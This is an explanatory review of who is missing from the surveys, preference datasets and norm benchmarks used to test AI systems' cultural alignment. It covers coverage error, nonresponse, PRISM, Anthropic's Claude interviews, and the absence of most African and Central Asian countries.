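# Who is still missing from cross-cultural AI evaluation data

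## What counts as a gap in cross-cultural evaluation data?

Cross-cultural evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) tests whether an AI system's answers about values and conduct match those of people in different societies. Researchers ask a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) a question that people have already answered, then measure how much the two answers differ. A *reference judgement* is a human answer used as the standard in this comparison.

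Reference judgements come mostly from international opinion surveys, studies in which people rate or choose between AI responses, and test sets that researchers write. These sources now list many countries and languages, but they hold few or no answers from much of Africa and Central Asia, from Indigenous and oral-tradition communities, from people who are offline or cannot read, and from speakers of most languages with little digital text. How much that matters depends on what is missing, and survey researchers have been developing terms to describe this since the 1940s.

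### From a survey answer to a test of a model

The World Values Survey asks adults in dozens of countries to rate whether acts such as cheating on taxes are justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) took 19 of these questions for 55 countries, averaged the answers within each country and rescaled the averages to run from −1 to 1. To score each model, they built pairs of opposed sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never", and computed the log probability that the model assigned to each. The difference, averaged over five pairs of opposed terms and two phrasings, was the model's moral score for that country and that act. The models were small and dated (GPT-2 was among them), so the scores are weak evidence about current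 systems, but the study clearly shows how a model can be judged by comparing its scores with people's survey answers.

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) pasted each survey question and its options into a prompt ending "my answer would be:" and recorded the option the model chose.

An average hides how people divide, so other studies compare shares. A common measure, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, set out in a review of this literature, is the total variation distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each possible answer:

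TV = ½ × Σ |model's share − human share|

In one example, respondents split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance between the two distributions is only 0.1, even though the model predicts 0% for an answer that 10% of respondents gave.

Whichever measure researchers choose, they treat people's survey answers as correct. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) treats World Values Survey answers "as a ground-truth", and *Mind the Gap* (2026) does the same with surveys on religion that Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran in 12 Asian countries and territories. GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of 2,556 questions behind *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), takes its human answers from both Pew and the World Values Survey. Wu and Bodhwani rightly insist that a claim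 of success on such a test means little until the researcher says whose preferences define success.

### Gaps, refusals and bad questions

A dataset's *target population* is the group of people it is meant to represent. The *sampling frame* is the list, map or panel from which researchers draw participants. A *coverage gap* is a part of the target population that has no chance, or almost none, of entering the dataset, usually because it is outside the frame.

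Some gaps result from decisions about whom to survey. *Sample Design* (Hubbard, Lin and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of a guide to surveys across countries, distinguishes the people researchers want to include from those they can include given cost, security and access. Round 6 of Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, excluded people in areas of armed conflict, national parks and institutions, and it required interviews to be in the national language or in an official local language for which a translation existed.

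Other gaps arise because fieldwork is difficult. Hubbard and colleagues describe a study of blindness in Tibet whose staff struggled to list the households of Nakchu, a high-altitude township of mostly nomadic herders, and included too few people from the roughest terrain. Ophthalmologists believe that Tibetans in the highest and least accessible places have the most eye disease, so the study probably missed the people most relevant to its question.

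Someone who is on the frame but declines to answer when an interviewer visits is a case of *non-response*, which differs from a coverage gap. Researchers know roughly whom they failed to interview and can go back to some of them, which they can't do with people missing from the frame. They can also correct for non-response by giving more weight to similar people who did answer, as *Mind the Gap* does with the weights that Pew supplies.

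Coverage gaps are not always easy to distinguish from nonresponse. Suppose an interviewer visits a house on the sampling frame and finds a woman who speaks only a language with no translated questionnaire. This may well happen to speakers of smaller languages, because the World Values Survey's rule, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), is to translate into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. The woman did not refuse to take part, but she had no chance to answer, so she belongs to the coverage gap even though her house is on the frame.

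A questionnaire posted on a website for anyone to answer has no sampling frame. *Undercoverage and nonresponse in web surveys* points out that researchers then cannot distinguish people who could not take part from people who chose not to.

Careless coding can also make missing answers count as opinions. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced "don't know", "no answer" and "not asked" with zero before averaging, to stop non-responses from influencing the result. But on a scale that starts at 1, the zeros lower the average. If nine out of ten people pick 4 and the tenth declines to answer, the country's average falls from 4 to 3.6, making it look more disapproving than anyone who answered.

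Some questions work badly no matter who answers them, a problem survey researchers call *measurement error*. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), a test set of short etiquette stories, contains a clear example. For each story, the model must say whether someone's behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The "neither" items pair a story with a rule from an unrelated culture, so the correct answer is that the rule does not apply. But one version of the test gives the model only the name of a country, without the rule on which the "neither" answer depends.

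In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested seven models. On average, the models identified 47% of the "neither" items when given the rule and 5% when given only the country. Recruiting more people would not fix those items. A related concern is measurement invariance, or whether a question that works in one group measures the same thing in another.

*The total survey error framework*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides survey errors into problems with whom researchers talk to and problems with what they learn from those conversations. Coverage gaps and non-response are problems of the first kind, bad questions are problems of the second, and fixing one kind does not fix the other.

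### Four levels of inclusion

Inclusion also comes in degrees. At the lowest level, a dataset names a country or a language. At the second, it contains text in the language or from the place, which a translator or a machine can supply without consulting anyone who lives there. At the third, people from the population have answered the questions. At the fourth, they have also helped to write them. Coverage is *nominal* when a dataset names a population but few or none of its members supplied judgements.

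NormAd includes norms for 75 countries, taken from the Cultural Atlas, which Australian organisations set up to teach the Australian public about other cultures. The Atlas is based partly on interviews with people from those cultures. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, turned the norms into stories in English. In the Egyptian example, Michael finishes all his food at a friend's dinner party. The correct answer is that he behaved unacceptably, because a guest should leave a little food to signify abundance.

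Rao and colleagues had crowd workers in the United States, Mexico and India check a sample of 300 stories, with three workers per story. They also report that people label the stories with 95.6% accuracy when they can see the rule, but that figure comes from two Indian graduate students. Anyone who has just read that guests should leave some food can tell that Michael broke the rule. The students' accuracy therefore shows that the stories are clear, but not whether Egyptians mind when a guest finishes all the food.

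So Egypt passes the first level. It has no text in Arabic at the second, and no Egyptian judged the finished story in any check that Rao and colleagues describe. The interviews behind the Cultural Atlas count partly towards the fourth level, though being interviewed about customs in general falls short of having a say in the test. The World Values Survey is much stronger on the third level, with more than 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions in its latest wave. It is less clear how well it does on the fourth, since each country mostly uses a translation of a common questionnaire.

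Large item counts can make nominal coverage look like more than it is. *Whose Norms?* (2026) starts with 6,640 scenarios from NormAd's stories and a second collection that spans 149 countries. It turns each scenario into 48 versions by varying the characters' ages, genders and countries, which produces 318,720 test items. Creating these versions does not by itself add respondents from any country.

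### How large an error a gap can cause

For a simple average or percentage, the damage has an exact formula. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives it for surveys that reach only internet users:

coverage error = uncovered share × (covered mean − uncovered mean)

The true mean is the covered share times the covered mean plus the uncovered share times the uncovered mean. Since the two shares add up to one, subtracting the true mean from the covered mean gives the formula.

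In a hypothetical country, 40% of adults are online and 60% are offline. If 70% of the online adults and 30% of the offline adults approve of some act, the true approval rate is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46%. A flawless random sample of internet users would give an estimate of 70%. The error is 24 points, which is the offline share (0.6) times the 40-point difference between the groups.

Surveying more people online reduces the random error but not the systematic error. With 1,000 respondents, the survey's estimate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points, but the estimate is still an incorrect 70%.

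One model might predict 70% approval in this country and another 46%. The first would have a total variation distance of 0 from the online reference and the second a distance of 0.24, so the benchmark would rank the less accurate model first.

Weighting may not correct the result. Researchers can count older or less educated internet users more heavily, but Bethlehem's condition for this to work is that, within each such category, the people who took part resemble those who did not. An online sample cannot show whether online and offline people of the same age and schooling judge alike. Without some offline answers or an assumption like Bethlehem's, researchers can only put bounds on the true figure.

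Not every gap produces a large error. Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) found that leaving out offline Americans moved only 9 of 406 survey items by five points or more. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because when about one adult in ten is offline, the online and offline groups must differ by about fifty points to produce a five-point error. In the hypothetical country, where 60% are offline, a difference of little more than eight points is enough. So although the Pew result is a good reason to worry less about web surveys in the United States, it offers little reassurance about places where most people are offline.

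Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025), in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, cite a later American study by Dutwin and Buskirk whose results seem more worrying. It found biases of at least 5% on more than 100 of 542 variables, with under 10% of the population offline. Those percentages are probably relative (an estimate of 20% where the true figure is 19%), since an error of five percentage points would again require a fifty-point difference between people online and offline. If so, the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

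As more people get online, the first term of the formula shrinks, but Bethlehem thought it quite possible that those still offline would become increasingly different from everyone else. If the hypothetical country went from 40% to 80% online while the difference between the groups grew from 40 to 60 points, the error would still be 12 points. In Europe, though, Gaia and colleagues found that bias fell between 2010 and 2019 for most of the variables they examined.

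Gaia and colleagues also stress that coverage error is specific to one sampling frame, one population and one statistic. If a small community makes up 2% of a country and differs from the rest by 40 points, leaving it out shifts the national figure by less than one point. Researchers who need only the national figure can ignore that gap, but they have no evidence for claiming that a model reflects the community's judgements, because 100% of that population is uncovered.

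### Overlapping groups

Several kinds of populations are missing. Some live in African and Central Asian countries where few studies collect any answers. Indigenous peoples often live in countries that every major dataset names. Oral-tradition communities pass on their norms mainly through speech, story, song and practice, though their members may read perfectly well. Non-literate people cannot read or write a short simple statement in any language. Speakers of low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for building or testing AI systems, include city professionals who are online all day in another language.

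One person can belong to most of these groups at once, so adding the groups' shares of the population can count people more than once. If 60% of a country is offline and 30% is non-literate, between 60% and 90% of the population is in at least one of the two groups. The overlap also means that removing one barrier may not be enough to include someone. A herder who receives a telephone still cannot answer a written questionnaire if she does not read, and reading it aloud to her will not help if nobody has translated it into her language.

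## Whom do the main datasets reach?

Few of the newer studies of what people want from AI send interviewers to meet participants. Most recruit from an online work platform, a polling company's panel or the organisers' own customers, so participants have to be online and usually able to read and type. Older household surveys still matter, even though newer samples are often much larger, because their interviewers can reach people without these means, such as a herder who has no telephone.

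### Surveys with an interviewer

The World Values Survey, whose seventh wave of fieldwork ran from 2017 to 2022, conducts most of its interviews face toface. Because the interviewer can read the questions aloud, people who have never used the internet or learned to read can take part if there is a questionnaire in a language they speak. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) calls the World Values Survey the most comprehensive long-running survey of values in the world, but warns that it skips some countries and has no recent data for others.

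A national sample of about a thousand is also too small to describe small groups. If a people makes up 5% of a country, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of them. An estimate from 50 answers has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to show much about what the group thinks. Even getting 50 answers assumes that interviewers visit remote districts as often as they should.

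AI researchers often discard answers even from people the surveys reach. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, point out that studies using the World Values Survey often treat each country's most frequent answer as the correct one. If 55% of a country's respondents choose one option and 45% choose another, the test leaves out the answer given by the 45%.

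The Inglehart–Welzel map, a popular summary of the survey, also hides the same people because it shows each country as a single point. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the survey's answers to two scales. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on individual autonomy ("self-expression"). According to Saakyan and colleagues, the two scales explain over 70% of the variance between countries, but that figure doesn't measure how much people within a country differ. A Quechua-speaking farmer in the Andes and a banker in Lima both get Peru's position on the map.

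Pew Research Center also uses interviewers for much of its international polling, at the door in some countries and by telephone in others. GlobalOpinionQA was an early attempt to reuse answers from Pew and the World Values Survey to test language models. It recruited no respondents of its own, so it has the strengths and gaps of both surveys. Each question has answers only from the countries where the pollsters asked it, so a country can appear in the dataset and still be missing from most of the questions.

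Some recent surveys about AI still use interviewers. For the United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), the polling agency GeoPoll surveyed about 1,000 people per country between November 2024 and January 2025, mainly by telephone but with web questionnaires in Germany and the United States. Telephone interviews exclude people who have no phone or don't share a language with the interviewer, but they can include people who can't read or have no internet connection. However, most of the sources that developers can use to compare a model's answers with people's have moved online.

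### Websites and online panels

The Moral Machine was an early online source of moral judgements about machines. Its website showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked whom the car should spare. Anyone who found the site could answer, and people from most of the world's countries did. But the researchers had no sampling frame, so this wide reach is little evidence that the visitors resembled other people in their countries.

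Online panels give researchers more control. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking workers through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then held six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. At the start of each conversation, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The project collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models in one month at the end of 2023.

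PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, according to the body of the paper. In the abstract, Kirk and colleagues describe them as being from 75 countries, which is also how the dataset is usually described. Recruitment was much more concentrated. They set a minimum of 300 participants each for the United Kingdom and the United States, where Prolific could match samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate country studies, one for each country where Prolific had more than one eligible worker. At least 600 participants, or 40%, should therefore have come through the British and American samples. That leaves at most 900 for the other 33 countries, or about 27 per country on average.

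PRISM's count of countries includes participants' countries of birth, so someone born in Ghana who has lived in Leeds for twenty years adds Ghana to it. There is a decent argument for counting her this way. Saakyan and colleagues prefer to judge a person's culture by country of birth or longest residence, because a recent migrant may not yet share the values of the place where she lives. They trust nationality less, since people with several nationalities may report whichever one brings the best-paid work. But birthplace, though it may be a reasonable guide to someone's upbringing, doesn't show that researchers reached anyone in Ghana. This distinction is easily lost when others reuse the data. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the 1,500 instructions that PRISM participants wrote for an imaginary AI system and described the responses as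 coming from "across 75 countries".

Kirk and colleagues tried to recruit a similar number of people from each region of the world, so that the countries with the most Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. They also balanced the number of men and women in each country where they could. These steps are sensible, but they balance only people who had already joined Prolific. Only 10% of participants said they were not at all familiar with language models, and 84% had used one, directly or inside another product. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample skews White, Western and educated.

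Researchers at Meta drew larger samples from fewer countries. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They then built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between AI responses, with annotators from the same five countries. The survey samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and the Community Alignment samples were balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

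This improves on 27 people per country. But quotas, like weighting, can't make the people who joined resemble those who couldn't. Everyone in the survey had to read the AI responses, and Indian participants read them in Hindi or English, so someone who reads only Tamil could not take part, whatever her age, gender or region. None of the five countries is in Africa or Central Asia.

Zhang and colleagues also identify a gap that better recruitment wouldn't close. In a preference study, people can choose only among the responses the models produce. Suppose a religious participant tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss, and she wants a reply that draws on her faith. If all the replies on offer are secular, she will pick one of them, and the dataset will record a preference she doesn't have.

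To see how often this might happen, Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. When they asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the method they used for Community Alignment, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. PRISM instead used responses from many models, which Zhang and colleagues found did not provide enough variety. Some of PRISM's participants may therefore have had no way to express what they wanted.

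### A company's own users

The largest of the newer sources comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by Claude about their hopes and fears for AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Unlike the Moral Machine, this study has a sampling frame, the list of account holders. Anthropic offers the interviewer on its free and paid personal plans, but not through Claude for Work, its product for businesses.

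Participants were less evenly spread across regions than the number of countries suggests. Anthropic's regional counts, rounded to the nearest thousand, put about 23,000 participants in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half the total. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 15% of the world's population but supplied about 2,000 participants, or 2.5%. South Asia supplied about 5,000 and North Africa about 1,000. Central Asia's count rounds to zero, which implies fewer than 500 participants.

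Anthropic nonetheless reports percentages for Central Asia, where 17% of participants had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain a difference that large, since even a random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of only about 3 points. The larger problem is that the sample isn't random. Claude users in Tashkent may be a smaller and more unusual part of the local population than Claude users in Toronto. If so, the comparison reflects differences in who uses Claude as well as differences in opinion.

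Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem. People in lower- and middle-income countries were more positive about AI than average, and one explanation it offers is that Claude users are likely to be early adopters excited about new technology. It also notes that participants were active users who had already found Claude valuable enough to keep using, and that the interview asked about hopes before fears. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic's later analysis of the same interviews, adds that the sample is limited to people with personal accounts who chose to respond. Because of these limits, the finding that at least 60% of participants in every country felt positive about AI is not much of a guide to public opinion in any of those countries.

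The interviews are also a weak source of reference judgements about right and wrong. Participants said what they would like AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude sorted their answers into categories such as "professional excellence" and "time freedom". A developer could learn what users want from a product, but not whether those users think it acceptable to report a relative to the police.

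| Source | When | People | Countries | Languages | How people entered | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, seventh wave | 2017–2022 | Over 1,000 in each country or region | 66 countries and regions | Every first language of at least 15% of a country's population | Mostly face-to-face interviews | Some countries missing or out of date, as Saakyan and colleagues note |
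| PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues | Nov–Dec 2023 | 1,500 | 75 by birth; recruitment in the UK, the US and 33 others | English | Paid online studies on Prolific | Skews White, Western and educated |
| Community Alignment and its survey, by Zhang and colleagues | Published 2026 | 15,000 in the survey; other annotators made 233,319 comparisons | 5 | English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi in the survey | YouGov samples for the survey; balanced samples of annotators for the dataset | The two value scales do not cover all variation in values |
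| Claude user interviews, by Anthropic | One week in Dec 2025 | 80,508 | 159 | 70 | Invitation to account holders | Active users who chose to respond |

### Two audits of the wider field

These are the best-known sources, and they might be unusually good or bad. Two reviews have looked at many more.

Wu and colleagues examined 105 text-only benchmarks for cultural alignment. One dated from 2020, 10 from 2022, 20 from 2023 and 74 from 2024 or later. Two of the reviewers labelled each benchmark by how it defines groups, using twelve categories. Region is used by 80 benchmarks and language by 61, but socioeconomic status by only 12, religion by 8 and ethnicity by 7. (The paper gives 37.9% for region, which is its share of all 211 labels; its share of benchmarks is 76%.) No category covers literacy or internet access specifically, though socioeconomic status may capture some of both. Three benchmarks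 define groups by online community.

The review classifies 102 of the 105 benchmarks (97.1%) as "majority-focused". Wu and colleagues based this label mainly on how each benchmark scores a model. They called a benchmark majority-focused if it rewards the model for matching a culture's typical or dominant pattern, and "diversity-aware" if it checks whether the model reproduces the spread of views within a group. The majority-focused label doesn't mean that a benchmark settles disagreements by majority vote or contains answers only from members of a majority. A benchmark with a wide range of annotators could still receive it.

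Only GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench and KorNAT measure disagreement within countries. GlobalOpinionQA and WorldValuesBench both reuse answers from the World Values Survey, a household survey that was not designed for testing AI. KorNAT covers South Korea.

Six of the 105 benchmarks address Singapore, which has large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities. None of the six examines differences by ethnicity, gender or socioeconomic status, so a model could do well on all of them while giving inaccurate answers about what Malay Singaporeans think.

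Saakyan and colleagues reviewed safety datasets, in which people rate whether a piece of text, an image or a chatbot's reply is harmful. They found 1,062 candidate records by searching major AI conferences and following citations. Only 8 datasets reported both demographics, such as age and gender, and some information about where the raters came from. The other datasets may have had broad pools of raters, but outsiders usually can't tell, which is itself a problem if the labels will be used to decide what counts as safe for people everywhere.

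Even the 8 datasets that qualified cover people unevenly. The raters in DIVE, a set of ratings of AI-generated images, were born in ten or more countries, but all live in the United Kingdom or the United States. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters belong to one cultural zone (a group of countries with similar positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map). Only D3 recorded raters' self-reported socioeconomic status. No study balanced its raters on all four of cultural background, age, gender and ethnicity.

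Saakyan and colleagues then estimated how much a narrow pool of raters might miss. They divided countries into four groups by which side of each Inglehart–Welzel scale they fall on, and looked for items that only one group would judge unsafe. One comment in D3 expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. All 5 raters from traditional, self-expression countries found it offensive, while none of the 8 raters from secular, self-expression countries did. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items fit this pattern, and researchers would label them safe if they left out the one group that judges them unsafe.

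The 10% figure is rough because the evidence for a single item can be very slight. For each group, the method estimates the probability that a majority would call the item unsafe, starting from the assumption that every rate of disapproval is equally likely. It then multiplies these probabilities to find the chance that one group objects and the others don't. Suppose an item has three raters from each of two groups, the minimum the method allows. If two raters in one group call it unsafe and none in the other do, the result is 0.64. This exceeds the 0.5 cut-off, so two votes are enough to make the item "culturally sensitive". A stricter cut-off of 0.7 lowers the overall rate to about 3%.

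The estimate could also be too low. It counts disagreements only among groups with enough raters, and it assigns every rater to a group by country. If a community is absent from the data, or its members differ from most people in their country, its objections don't affect the result. Saakyan and colleagues accept that the true rate could be higher or lower than they found.

### More countries, similar people

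The number of countries in these sources has risen. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries and wrote in English, and two years later Anthropic interviewed people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The range of people who could take part within each country grew much less. Both groups were adults with internet access who could read and type, and who had either signed up for paid studies or opened an account with an AI company.

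Online samples from new countries can still reveal differences that a survey of one country would miss. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the Global AI Dialogues, a study in which people from several countries agreed that AI used in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean that its output should be good, while Japanese and German participants thought it meant that the system should adapt to each student.

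But people also vary widely within each country. Zhang and colleagues used survey participants' preferences among AI responses to score each person on the two Inglehart–Welzel scales. In all five countries, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. If people already registered with a polling company differ this much, researchers might get a wider range of judgements by sampling one country more thoroughly than by adding ten more countries through the same platform.

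Some evidence suggests that demographic balance within countries affects what researchers can detect. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether the effects of age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity on safety ratings differ between cultures. For example, the difference between young women's and older men's ratings might be larger in Latin America than in East Asia. They found clear evidence of such variation only in D3, the one dataset whose creators had balanced age and gender within each cultural zone. D3 is also the largest of the eight datasets, which may partly explain the result.

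Household surveys reach some people who are offline or cannot read, so researchers have some of their answers on whether it is justifiable to cheat on taxes or have an abortion. But PRISM, Community Alignment and the Claude interviews, which ask people directly about AI systems or those systems' responses, have almost no way of including these people.

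## Which countries in Africa and Central Asia are missing?

Interviewers can reach people who are offline or cannot read, but only in the countries they visit. Most of Africa's 54 states are missing from both the latest complete wave of the World Values Survey and the main datasets of social norms. The survey covers the five Central Asian states (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) much better, but at least one of the main norm datasets includes none of them.

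### Counting the countries

The seventh wave of the survey covered eight African countries and every Central Asian state except Turkmenistan, according to the country table in *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a page from the German data archive GESIS. Interviewers questioned people face to face in all twelve countries.

The European Values Study, the survey's European partner, notes that Uzbekistan and India were added only in the final update in April 2024, so researchers still using the 2022 file will count three Central Asian countries. Some answers are also getting old, with Nigeria's dating from the winter of 2017–2018 and Kazakhstan's from the autumn of 2018.

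The next wave of the World Values Survey should add at least South Africa, which the seventh wave missed and which has already supplied its data. The new wave began in January 2024 and is due to finish in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, published by the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, describes a South African sample roughly three times the size of those in other countries.

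If participants are counted by where they live rather than where they were born, PRISM misses at least 26 of the 59 states in Africa and Central Asia. The real number must be considerably higher, because its 33 country studies outside Britain and the United States also covered other regions.

The norm datasets also leave out most of Africa. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman et al., 2026) introduced CultureLens, a test set of 9,261 scenarios about social norms in 75 countries. In a scenario set in Thailand, a colleague has presented a project plan with several errors, and the model must choose whether to point them out directly or indirectly, with "indirectly" scored as correct. Nine of the countries are African, and none is in West or Central Africa. CultureLens therefore omits Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, but includes Tonga, which has about 100,000 people.

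| Region | In the World Values Survey, seventh wave | In CultureLens | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Africa | Egypt, Libya, Morocco, Tunisia | Egypt, Sudan | Algeria |
| West Africa | Nigeria | None | Benin, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Mauritania, Niger, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Togo |
| Central Africa | None | None | Angola, Cameroon, Central African Republic, Chad, Republic of the Congo, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, São Tomé and Príncipe |
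| East Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Zimbabwe | Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritius, Somalia, South Sudan, Zimbabwe | Burundi, Comoros, Djibouti, Eritrea, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda, Seychelles, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia |
| Southern Africa | None | South Africa | Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Namibia |
| Central Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | None | Turkmenistan |

Only four African countries appear on both lists. Together, the lists cover 13 and miss 41, where roughly half of Africa's people live.

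Claude users in many of the 41 probably took part in Anthropic's interviews, but those did not ask about right and wrong.

Regional labels can make African coverage look better than it is. Rao and colleagues group the stories in NormAd by zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and the largest zone, "African / Islamic", has 687 of the 2,633 stories. But this zone combines African countries with others such as Saudi Arabia, so a model could score well on it without scoring well on the stories about African countries.

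### A list made for Australians

CultureLens and NormAd both cover 75 countries, and both draw directly on the Cultural Atlas. For CultureLens, Arif and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to extract norms from the sections of each country's profile, while for NormAd, Rao and colleagues used only the material on etiquette. The two datasets therefore probably name nearly the same countries. A developer who tests a model on both gets more questions, but few if any more countries.

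The Atlas's researchers chose its countries for a purpose unrelated to AI. According to the Cultural Atlas' *About* page, the broadcaster SBS and two other Australian organisations created it in 2016, partly to improve social cohesion in Australia. The researchers profile migrant populations that appear in Australian government records. According to the Cultural Atlas' *FAQ*, they began with the largest groups in the 2016 census and add others in order of size. Countries with few emigrants in Australia are therefore added later, even if their own populations are large. Communities can speed up a profile by helping to develop it, which favours groups that are already well organised in Australia.

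This order makes sense for an Australian teacher who wants to avoid offending a Tongan family, but much less sense for testing a model that people use in Lagos.

The Atlas's purpose may also lead it to give more attention to groups within a country that find it easier to migrate to Australia. If many of a country's migrants belong to a minority religion, for example, the profile may emphasise that religion. Most of the people the Atlas consults are based in Australia, so Somalia's profile may draw on Somalis in Melbourne without including anyone in Mogadishu. The Atlas warns that migrants who settled in Australia decades ago may see their original culture differently from people living in it today.

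Arif and colleagues had three annotators rate how well their scenarios reflected the documented norms, and the average score was 4.79 out of 5. But a scenario can match the Atlas even where the Atlas is wrong or out of date. The World Values Survey offers some outside evidence about values, but its seventh wave covers only four of the nine African countries in CultureLens.

The missing countries also limit what researchers can learn from CultureLens. Arif and colleagues gave three open models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, a country's name and a false norm, such as that Thais generally criticise others directly. When the models wrote their own advice, only 16% to 43% of their answers fitted the documented norm, compared with 58% to 75% when the prompt gave only the country. The models also tended to do worse when given false norms for countries whose real norms they were less accurate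 about. If this pattern holds outside the test's 75 countries, models may be especially easy to mislead about places such as Chad. Researchers couldn't detect this with CultureLens, because it has no documented norm for Chad to check answers against.

Arif and colleagues found that further training on examples of false norms greatly increased the share of answers that fitted the documented norm, to between 85% and 93%, even for eight countries they had kept out of the training data. This is encouraging because the models seem to have learned a general tendency to challenge claims in the prompt. But all eight countries also came from the Atlas, and the models may have more information about them than about Chad.

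### Why countries drop out

Country lists rarely include the reasons a country is missing, so readers have to infer them. Several reasons may apply to the same country.

In Turkmenistan, the most likely obstacle is government permission, because the state tolerates little independent research. But a country's absence from a list doesn't show whether officials refused a survey or nobody proposed one.

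Armed conflict keeps interviewers out of some places, but a survey can skip those areas and still visit the rest of the country, as Afrobarometer's sixth round did. The country then appears in the data, but the people living through the conflict don't. Conflict may even have helped add countries to CultureLens. Somalia, Sudan and South Sudan are all absent from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, but refugees from all three have settled in Australia, and the Atlas has profiles of them.

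Cost is a particular problem for small countries. The World Values Survey generally asks for an effective sample (the size after adjusting for how the sample was drawn) of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants. A survey of the Seychelles, which has little more than 100,000 people, would therefore be nearly as large as one of Tanzania. A funder who wants to represent the most people for the money will choose Tanzania.

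Researchers at Google faced a similar trade-off. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) used automated methods to collect cultural items, such as dishes and festivals, from 29 countries. They also asked local people to contribute items that are hard to find online, but because this was expensive, they limited it to nine countries, chosen to represent different regions and language families. This was a reasonable way to spread a small budget around the world, but it included only one of Africa's 54 countries, Ghana.

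Online studies such as PRISM avoid the expense of sending out interviewers, but they can still miss a peaceful country with a cooperative government if hardly anyone there has joined the recruitment platform.

Where no local body can pay for a survey, a country's place in the data may also depend on whether a foreign research project needs it. The World Values Survey's documentation for Zimbabwe names the TrustGov Project at the University of Southampton, in England, as the sponsor of the 2020 survey. If that project had chosen another country, Zimbabwe might well be missing from the seventh wave. Britain's survey, by contrast, has a domestic funder. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports a £1 million grant from the Economic and Social Research Council for the 2026 round.

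### What regional surveys could add

Most of the 41 missing African countries already have national surveys that AI researchers could use. Afrobarometer has interviewed people in person about their attitudes and experiences for 27 years. Its first round covered 12 countries, according to a history of the project from Stellenbosch University. Nine of them (Botswana, Ghana, Lesotho, Malawi, Mali, Namibia, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia) are in neither the seventh wave of the World Values Survey nor CultureLens.

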